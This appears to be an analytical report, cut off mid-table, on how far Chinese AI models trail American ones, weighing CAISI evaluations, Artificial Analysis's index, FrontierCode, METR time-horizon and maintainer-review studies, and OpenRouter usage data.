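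It also tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safety filters off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right way to measure ability, but ordinary customers can't buy these versions. The filters matter mainly in cybersecurity, where they would block some requests.

The lag may have shrunk to six months only because the test suite changed, not because China gained two months between April and June. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and added a test of writing software exploits. The new report also rounds the ability scale differently, with 400 points multiplying the odds by 10, so the 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro now means about 14 times the odds instead of 12.5.

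### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI's reports on the next Chinese models cover only cybersecurity. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights. The two agencies explain in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks.

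Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of Z.ai's older GLM-5.2 at 24% but clearly behind the leading models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that in September CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model so far in cybersecurity. Their own tests at Anthropic showed that the model could build complete software exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier.

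Hacking draws on programming skill, so these results make it unlikely that the newer models' coding ability comes only from memorised answers. But they can't confirm the coding scores in Moonshot's or Z.ai's release tables. Neither report includes a PortBench result, which would be the most direct test of whether the newer models have closed the gap that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 showed.

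## Independent rankings and tests kept private

CAISI has not published a PortBench result for the newest Chinese models, so most of the evidence on how they do on private tests comes from companies. The largest source is Artificial Analysis, which rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October 2026 so that tests that are private or have withheld answers make up 60% of the weight. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in the old version and 12 points behind in the new one.

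The scores on the individual tests show that most of the 12 points have causes other than the old public tests leaking into the training data of Chinese models.

### How the index works

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category counts for a quarter. Artificial Analysis runs every model itself under the same conditions and publishes its prompts and settings.

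| Test | Content | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects with thousands of source files | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks in a terminal | 10% | No |
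| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks in a terminal | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall, with credit for not guessing | 15% | Mostly |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | No |

These tests are kept private in different ways. Artificial Analysis owns AA-Briefcase and publishes only a small example set. The software company Zapier has a public version of AutomationBench but withholds the 657 tasks that count here. Artificial Analysis doesn't disclose which 40 of CritPt's 70 problems it counts, and an official server grades the answers.

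Most of the tests produce a percentage, which goes straight into the average. AA-Briefcase produces a chess-style rating R, which the firm converts to a share with the formula

(R − 500)/2000

and limits to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 rating points is therefore worth 5 percentage points on that test and 0.75 points on the index.

Artificial Analysis lists the ten tests in the previous version of the index, 4.3.2, on its page for K3.1 Pro. They already included AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench and AA-Omniscience, so the old index had some private material. Version 5 dropped three tests, which covered office work, scientific programming and long documents. It added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, and it replaced or revised the physics, recall and academic questions. The subjects, the difficulty and the amount of private material all changed at once.

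### FrontierCode 2.0

FrontierCode belongs to Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says the first version is meant to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) contrasts its tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which asks for a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library. The Terminal-Bench instructions list what the agent can leave out, describe the hidden tests and specify a 5,000-fold speed-up. A FrontierCode task is closer to an informal request from a colleague. The agent has to work out from the existing code which conventions to follow and what else needs to change. If the request describes a bug that also exists in a parallel piece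 of code, the agent should fix both.

Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts at each of the 132 tasks. The grader runs hidden tests and has a language model, GPT-6 Luna, check the change against a list of criteria. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that fails one. An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, or if an automatic check of the run finds that the agent looked up the solution. Any other attempt gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

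The blocking rule turns small differences in quality into large differences in score. Suppose a task has seven blocking criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the model meets all seven in 48% of its attempts (0.9⁷). A model that meets each one 95% of the time meets all seven in 70% of its attempts.

Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria than its predecessor, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. Cognition published results for eight models on versions 2.0 and 1.1, with each model at its best effort setting.

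| Model | Country | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | US | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | US | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | US | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | US | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | US | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| SWE-2 | US | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
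| Kimi K3 | China | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Kimi K3 was 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on the old version of FrontierCode and 28 behind on the new one. The benchmark was private both before and after the update, so leaked public answers are an unlikely cause. Harder tasks and stricter grading alone can nearly triple a gap. Scores for the American models from Google and Meta fell almost as far as those for the Chinese models, and only the two leaders avoided a large drop.

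### The new ranking

On version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55, according to Artificial Analysis. Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, and K3.1 Pro scored 46.

On version 4.3.2, K3.1 Pro had scored 55 and ranked fourth. Franzen reported at the time that it had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the index. A few days later Astra was 11 points ahead, although neither model had changed.

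The announcement of version 5 also gave a much wider gap, of 26 points, for models whose weights people could already download. The best of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. The 26-point figure went out of date just over a week later, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The gap for downloadable models is now the same as K3.1 Pro's, which EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put at 11 to 12 points in early December.

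### Where the 12 points come from

If leaked answers had inflated K3.1 Pro's old score, the model should trail Opus 5.5 by more on private tests than on public ones. The published scores allow a partial check. Each test's contribution to the gap is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two models' scores. For Terminal-Bench-Science, this is 0.15 × (59 − 34), or 3.75 points.

| Test | Private | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
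|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 at least |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

The FrontierCode row is a bound. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best open-weight score there, 28%, so K3.1 Pro cannot have scored more.

The two public tests account for about 6.9 of the 12 points and the two private ones for at least 4.3, although each pair has a combined weight of 25%. The private pair would account for as many points as the public pair only if K3.1 Pro had scored as low as about 11% on FrontierCode. That is unlikely, because its predecessor K3 scored 17.7% in Cognition's own test.

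The other five tests make up half of the index and can add only about one point to the gap, or two if the totals were rounded unfavourably. K3.1 Pro may lead on some and trail on others, but on average across them it is close to Opus 5.5. Most of that half is private too, since it includes AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench and AA-Omniscience.

The widest gaps are on tests that anyone can download, which is the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. The HLE-Diamond results are especially hard to explain by leaked answers. Its 1,000 questions are a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, which was in the old index and has been public for a long time. A model that had memorised the exam should still do well on the selection, but Kimi K3 scored 46.9% on the old exam and 26.9% on HLE-Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the newer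 set includes 272 questions with images and the firm ran the older one with text only.

The change of subjects doesn't explain everything either. Without Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, and with the other weights scaled up to fill their place, the gap would be about 7 points, still more than twice the old 3. Harder questions probably explain part of the rest. To make the CritPt subset, Artificial Analysis removed 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro both solve all 30, their 16-point gap on the subset would be only 9 points on the full 70 problems. (With 40 problems, even the 16 points could be chance.)

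Questions from the old tests may still have leaked and raised the scores of every developer's models, which a comparison between two models would not detect. A more direct check would compare a model's scores on public and private questions that are otherwise alike. Artificial Analysis has in effect built such a check by adjusting the new public sample of AA-Omniscience so that models get consistent results on it and on the private questions. A model that later does much better on the public sample than on the private set has probably seen the public questions.

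### Terminal-Bench 4.0 against FrontierCode

One pair of results does fit the suspicion. K3.1 Pro led every model on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, but trailed Opus 5.5 by at least 18 points on the private FrontierCode. With 132 tasks, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

Both tests are about coding, so differences in subject matter are less of a problem here than in the index as a whole. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to K3.1 Pro, and 42% on FrontierCode. A reader who knew only the Terminal-Bench scores would have expected the two models to be about equally good at writing mergeable code, but their FrontierCode scores differ by at least 14 points.

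K3.1 Pro's history supports the same conclusion. The extra training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro raised its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score by 54 points. On FrontierCode, K3 scored 17.7% in Cognition's set-up and K3.1 Pro scored at most 28% in Artificial Analysis's, a gain of at most about 10 points if the set-ups are comparable. Moonshot's training evidently improved whatever Terminal-Bench measures far more than it improved the things a maintainer looks for.

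It is harder to tell whether Moonshot trained toward the test. Terminal-Bench tasks suit reinforcement learning as well as contest problems do, so any developer that trained heavily on similar tasks would get a similar pattern without looking at the benchmark. FrontierCode rewards guessing what a person wants, which is harder to train because it is harder to grade. The contrast therefore shows that K3.1 Pro's lead on Terminal-Bench does not carry over to mergeable code, but not whether that lead comes from memorised tasks, training toward the test, or legitimate specialisation in well-specified work. A private set of new terminal tasks, in the same format and at the same difficulty, could at least rule out memorisation.

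The distinction may not matter much to a buyer. Someone who writes detailed specifications with automatic checks will get more out of K3.1 Pro than someone who sends it one-line requests.

### Moonshot's table for Kimi K3 and outside results

Several outside testers examined Kimi K3 within days of its release in July 2026, which allows a comparison with the results from its developer, Moonshot. In Moonshot's table, K3 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks.

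Outside results mostly agreed about agentic work. K3 scored 57 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are entirely private, Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1543, second to Claude Fable 5 (1574) and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1501) and Opus 4.8 (1347). K3 met 51% of the pass-or-fail criteria, compared with 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the judges liked the presentation of its documents less. Moonshot could not have trained on these tasks unless they had leaked from Artificial Analysis, so this is some of the best evidence that K3's ability is real.

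Artificial Analysis uses three language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge AA-Briefcase, so that no model family benefits too much from judging its own work. The panel includes no Chinese model, but K3 came second despite any bias the judges may have had towards American writing.

K3 looked much weaker in mathematics. According to scaling01, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, in Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The outside results supported what Moonshot's table covered, but the table was misleading because it left out any comparable mathematics test.

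K3's later scores also varied widely with the benchmark's difficulty. In Artificial Analysis's tests, it solved 85.0% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 12.6% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Both versions are public.

### From points to months

A gap of 12 points means little to someone who doesn't know how fast models improve, so many analysts convert it into time. They usually measure how long ago the leading models had the follower's current score, which scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's best score, and estimating it requires a forecast.

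Epoch AI's conversion uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Like CAISI's ability score, it relies on item response theory, but it treats each benchmark as one unit and gives it a slope as well as a difficulty. If a model has capability C, and a benchmark has difficulty D and slope α, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. If two models are 8 points apart and the weaker one scores 50%, the stronger one scores 69% with a slope of 0.1 and 92% with a slope of 0.3. The fitting procedure estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so nobody has to choose weights by hand, and a model can get an overall score even if it hasn't taken every test.

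According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Scores for single models are quite uncertain, which the average doesn't show. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.5 and came out five months earlier, so by these scores K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Epoch AI's range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom is below the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the top is above that of GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6.

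Four estimates of the lag use broadly similar methods and still differ by a factor of three or more.

| Estimate | Scale | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index at the time | Kimi K3 and US models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | ECI | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
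| scaling01, July 2026 | ECI | Kimi K3 and US models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The second row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed ones. EconoTimes links the figure to the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one scale. Raschka reports a lag of 177 days for Ergo, a new model from the American company Amazon, nearly twice as long as for K3.1 Pro. A long lag therefore does not by itself indicate that a model is Chinese.

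scaling01's two estimates are the most instructive, because they are for the same model at the same time. On Artificial Analysis's index, agentic work and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight, and K3 is good at those. The ECI estimate included FrontierMath and other tests where K3 is weaker. The choice of tests alone changed the lag from about six weeks to about five months. It also explains much of CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

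The ECI figure for K3 is only partly independent. Epoch AI had not yet published a score, so scaling01 calculated one using some benchmark results that Moonshot had reported itself. scaling01 still prefers the ECI because it accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, and regards Artificial Analysis's index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Both descriptions are fair, but a single capability number describes K3 as poorly as it does V4 Pro, since K3 is near the front on office work and far behind in mathematics.

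The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. When scaling01 fitted smooth trend lines to each country's best models instead of comparing neighbouring models, the two lags grew to 2.9 and 6.1 months. Projecting the ECI trend forward gives a longer gap of 11 months, with Chinese models matching Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, in March 2027.

### Percentages of a rating

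Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, has reported the gap between the top American and Chinese models as a percentage of their Arena ratings. This percentage has no meaning because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. A gap of one or two percent is therefore not necessarily negligible.

Arena's prediction of how often one model will beat another depends only on the difference in points between their ratings. A model rated 1,500 should win about 54% of votes against one rated 1,475, and its rating is 1.7% higher. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the prediction would still be 54%, but the first model's rating would be 5.3% higher.

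One such shift occurred on GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks, where Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Kimi K3 at 1668 in July. The firm has since changed how it calculates and anchors the ratings, but not the tasks, and K3's rating is now 1543. A rating gap is easier to judge when converted into an expected share of wins.

### Evaluators in Hong Kong and mainland China

American organisations produced most of the rankings so far. *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at the University of Hong Kong, tested 37 American and Chinese models released up to September 2025. It did not reach the opposite conclusion to CAISI's, though a critic of CAISI quoted earlier would not have been surprised if a Chinese tester had.

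Half of the study covered questions that combine text and images, some of them from Chinese school and university entrance exams. Twenty-nine postgraduate students from Chinese universities scored the answers. GPT-5 came first with 91 points. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro tied for fourth with 85, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 81.

The other half used problems from mathematics olympiads, and three people from olympiad training teams marked the solutions. The gap was much wider on these problems. GPT-5 scored 48 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44, while the best Chinese models scored 28. Doubao, which had been close to the leaders on images, scored 20.

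Any national bias among the evaluators would have favoured the Chinese models, as would the choice of language, so the American lead in this study is fairly convincing. But the study is more than a year old, and the versions it compared were not equally recent. For example, it included Kimi-k1.5 although Moonshot had already released K2. GAIR, the Chinese research group whose AIME results are discussed above, also found that Chinese models' scores fell slightly more than Western models' on a new exam. Neither result supports the idea that Chinese models trail only when Americans do the testing.

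### What secrecy costs

Withholding the tasks keeps them out of training data, but it also stops outsiders from reading them, which is the main way people have found faulty tests. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro, and Z.ai could repair Terminal-Bench 2.0, because both companies could read the tasks. FrontierCode's tasks are private, so outsiders couldn't tell if a third of its tests were unfair.

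Cognition says its reviewers kept finding subtle mistakes in the changes that projects had merged, so its reference solutions differ from those changes in 80% of the tasks. This should also make a memorised fix less useful. Readers have to rely on Cognition's account of how well the reviewers did.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results too. It argues that software engineering by agents is "far from solved", and a benchmark on which the best model scores 46% supports the case for a specialised product like Devin. It could also choose tasks that suit its own models, though the published scores don't suggest that it did. Its SWE-2 model fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

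Artificial Analysis ran FrontierCode 2.0 in its own harness and got nearly the same results as Cognition for the leaders. It scored Opus 5.5 at 46%, against Cognition's 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42%, against 42.8%. On version 1.1, the two companies' scores for Kimi K3 differed by less than a point. This agreement shows that Cognition reports its scores honestly, but not that the tasks are fair, since both companies used the same ones. Other listings may not be independent checks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, for instance, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard.

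A private test also becomes less private with use. To test a closed model, the evaluator has to send every task to the developer's servers. The same was true of K3.1 Pro in October, when only Moonshot was serving it. The developer may have promised not to keep the tasks or train on them, but the evaluator can't verify that it complies. Withholding the answers, as with CritPt, gives some protection, but a developer that has the questions can pay experts to solve them.

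Owners can reduce these drawbacks while keeping their tests private. Companies can publish retired tasks or admit an outside group, as CAISI could with PortBench. With an open-weight model such as K3.1 Pro, an evaluator with enough hardware can also download the model and run it on a machine cut off from the internet, so that Moonshot never sees the tasks. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do the same with Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

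## Evidence from real software work and usage

FrontierCode relies largely on a language model to judge whether a maintainer would merge a change. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers directly.

### What maintainers would merge

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of them had passed its tests. METR asked the maintainers to treat each patch like any other pull request and either accept it or request changes and give the main reason. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each one.

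Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with mergeable patches for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower in maintainer review than on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer reviewed every patch, so its exact size depends a lot on the reviewer.

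Maintainers rejected some patches for code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke something else or did not fix the issue, although it had passed the tests. This agrees with the audits that found lenient tests in SWE-bench. METR found little sign that the tests also reject acceptable patches. On 27 tasks, maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they would have accepted a failed patch on only one. OpenAI's audit suggests there should be more such cases, but METR did not pick the 27 tasks at random.

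The study's conditions differed from normal work. The models had one attempt at each patch, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. The maintainers also had to review without the project's automatic checks. On the other hand, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which they would normally ask for. METR does not conclude that models cannot write mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

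The study tested only American models, GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest being Sonnet 4.5. It therefore can't show whether maintainers would reject a larger share of Chinese models' test-passing patches. It isn't safe to assume the share would be the same, because models with similar test results can differ in code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks (61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

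Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, entered Arena's ranking for website code in first place. The ranking uses blind votes by people, so this is good evidence that people like the pages K3 builds. But voters can judge a page without reading its code, so their votes may not reflect how easy the code is to maintain.

### How long a task a model can finish

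Most SWE-bench tasks are short, and a model that handles a ten-minute fix may fail at a task that takes a person a day. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring this with a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

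p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task. It is not how long the model works, which is usually several times less. The people METR times are also new to the code, like a fresh hire, so someone who knows the project would finish sooner.

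METR's log of results up to May 2026 includes several Chinese models, most recently Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* gives Kimi's time horizon as 58 minutes, on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is more than eight months older. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. In an earlier test, METR found DeepSeek's mid-2025 models level with the best models of late 2024.

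In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 7 points below GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. According to the formula, a gap that small is consistent with a horizon less than half as long as GPT-5's. The table assumes β = 1 for both models, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Time a person needs | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 85% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 49% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 53% |
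| 8 hours | 11% | 22% |

The two models are 8 points apart on ten-minute tasks and about 20 points apart on two-hour tasks. A model with a shorter time horizon will therefore look close to the leader on a benchmark made mostly of short fixes, even if its developer did nothing to inflate the score.

The horizon estimates are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kimi's interval is probably narrower, since METR has more short tasks than long ones, but a factor of 2.4 between two models is still not decisive. Kimi was also run through an outside host, Novita AI, and faults at such hosts can lower a model's score.

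The choice of curve also affects the measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet got a horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none lasting two to four hours. The post objects to comparing the US with China, or open models with closed ones, using "just 14 samples". METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

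Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that the best open models are 4.4 months behind the closed ones. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so this lead means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. That gap is smaller than the one between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5. But Mozilla used the newer version of METR's task set, and *louismegatron's shortform* found no Chinese models in it at the time. Mozilla also lists Epoch AI as a source and calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, so the estimate probably rests partly on other benchmarks. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that Chinese models have caught up on long tasks.

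A current comparison would pair Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1. Raschka found the two about level on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Both may be too strong for METR's older tasks, since METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

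### From tidy tasks to real ones

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they have clear instructions and a program can grade them. In the merge study, METR calculated horizons twice from the same patches, once using the tests and once using the maintainers' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8, and GPT-5's from 39 minutes to 2. SWE-bench has too few long tasks for these figures to be precise, but both models' horizons were clearly shorter when based on the maintainers' decisions.

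Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those estimates were extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index rather than measured directly, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the gap between test and practice is large for the leading American models, so a shortfall in a Chinese model's everyday performance is not proof that its developer gamed the tests.

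### SemiAnalysis's assessment

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, has compared its own test results with its staff's preferences. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined four benchmarks of agentic work, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 on this measure after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They calculate that open models now close such gaps about twice as fast as in the previous generation.

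Cloutier and colleagues say that "no one" did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025. They think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined measure, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. Cloutier and colleagues say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because developers can easily train toward public benchmarks.

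This is the informal preference of one firm, whose staff knew which model they were using, and it could reflect the product as well as the model. The firm saw the same kind of mismatch between two American models. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on the firm's benchmarks but was not better to use, which Cloutier and colleagues attribute to its cruder harness.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one account. According to Axios, its five most-used models by weekly tokens in July 2026 all came from the Chinese companies Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among August's top ten by tokens, seven of them Chinese.

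Switching models on OpenRouter is easy, and developers are unlikely to keep sending work to a model that can't do it, so the traffic is evidence that Chinese models are useful for something. It is much weaker evidence that they match the best American models, because customers also choose on price. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, as Axios points out, so businesses can use cheap models for routine coding, summarising, data extraction and customer service, and save expensive ones for their hardest problems. A model can therefore lead a ranking by tokens because it does a large amount of easy work.

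Revenue gives a different impression from token counts. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since Claude Code's general release in May 2025. Many customers evidently pay a premium for a closed model when cheaper models are readily available, though some may be paying for the product, support or a supplier their lawyers accept, rather than the model itself.

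Privacy and control also affect the choice. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't have to send its code to anyone, as it would if it used the developer's API in China. With downloaded weights, it can also keep using the same version for as long as it likes. Developers of closed models can change their terms, as Anthropic did in January 2026 when it stopped people from using their Claude subscriptions through OpenCode, an independent coding agent. Huxiu's *OpenCode在Claude Code等巨头夹缝中崛起* (2026) reports that the dispute brought OpenCode a surge of users.

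Control matters even more to a company that wants to train a model further. Cursor built a coding model of its own from the weights of one of Moonshot's Kimi models. It could not have started from Claude or the main GPT models, which are closed. Its choice suggests that Kimi was a good base among the models it could get, but not that Kimi was better than Claude. Because Cursor added its own training, customers' satisfaction with the result is only weak evidence of the original model's quality.

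A survey of developers by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, suggests that quality isn't the main obstacle to using open models. In the survey, 17% of respondents named poor model performance as a challenge, compared with 27% who named the cost of infrastructure. Open models still reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap Mozilla attributes to tooling. These results cover open models from every country, so they are only indirect evidence about Chinese ones.

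### One server rack

In late October 2026, Dax Raad, a co-founder of OpenCode, estimated that a single high-end Nvidia server rack, costing $6 million to $7 million, could have handled nearly all of the DeepSeek traffic on OpenRouter on 27 October. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026), which draws on a Business Insider story, calls this surprisingly little computing power given the attention Chinese models receive.

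The estimate helps correct headlines about Chinese models "dominating" OpenRouter, because OpenRouter is a small market and a model can rank first there while doing only a small amount of work. Token counts may also exaggerate that work, since the server has already processed and stored much of the text a coding agent sends.

But the estimate covers only one marketplace, and several others are larger. According to Huxiu, OpenCode handles 7 trillion tokens a day, more than OpenRouter. Cloutier and colleagues put Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, at over 40 trillion a day in August. If OpenRouter's volume was still below 7 trillion then, Fireworks handled about six times as much.

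OpenRouter's figures also exclude requests sent directly to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own API and everything that companies run on their own machines, which makes Chinese open-weight models look less popular than they are. Excluding people who use Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini through a subscription or a cloud contract has the opposite effect. Nobody can work out the two groups' overall market shares from these figures, and neither OpenRouter's rankings nor Raad's estimate measures quality.

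Raad has mixed incentives. OpenCode makes money by selling access to models, so it benefits if OpenRouter looks small. But it relies mainly on open models, so it has no obvious reason to make them look unpopular.

### What a successful change costs

For a buyer, a cheaper model with a lower score can be the better choice or a false economy. Let a be the price of one attempt, r the cost of having a person review it, and p the share of attempts the reviewer accepts. Over many tasks, the cost per accepted change is

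(a + r)/p = a/p + r/p

The first term is the price per attempt divided by the success rate. The second is the cost of review, which the buyer pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones.

In a hypothetical comparison, one model costs $2 per attempt and a reviewer accepts 40% of its changes, while another costs $8 per attempt and the reviewer accepts 60%. The reviewer's time costs $1 a minute.

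| Review time per attempt | Cheap model, cost per accepted change | Expensive model, cost per accepted change |
|---|---|---|
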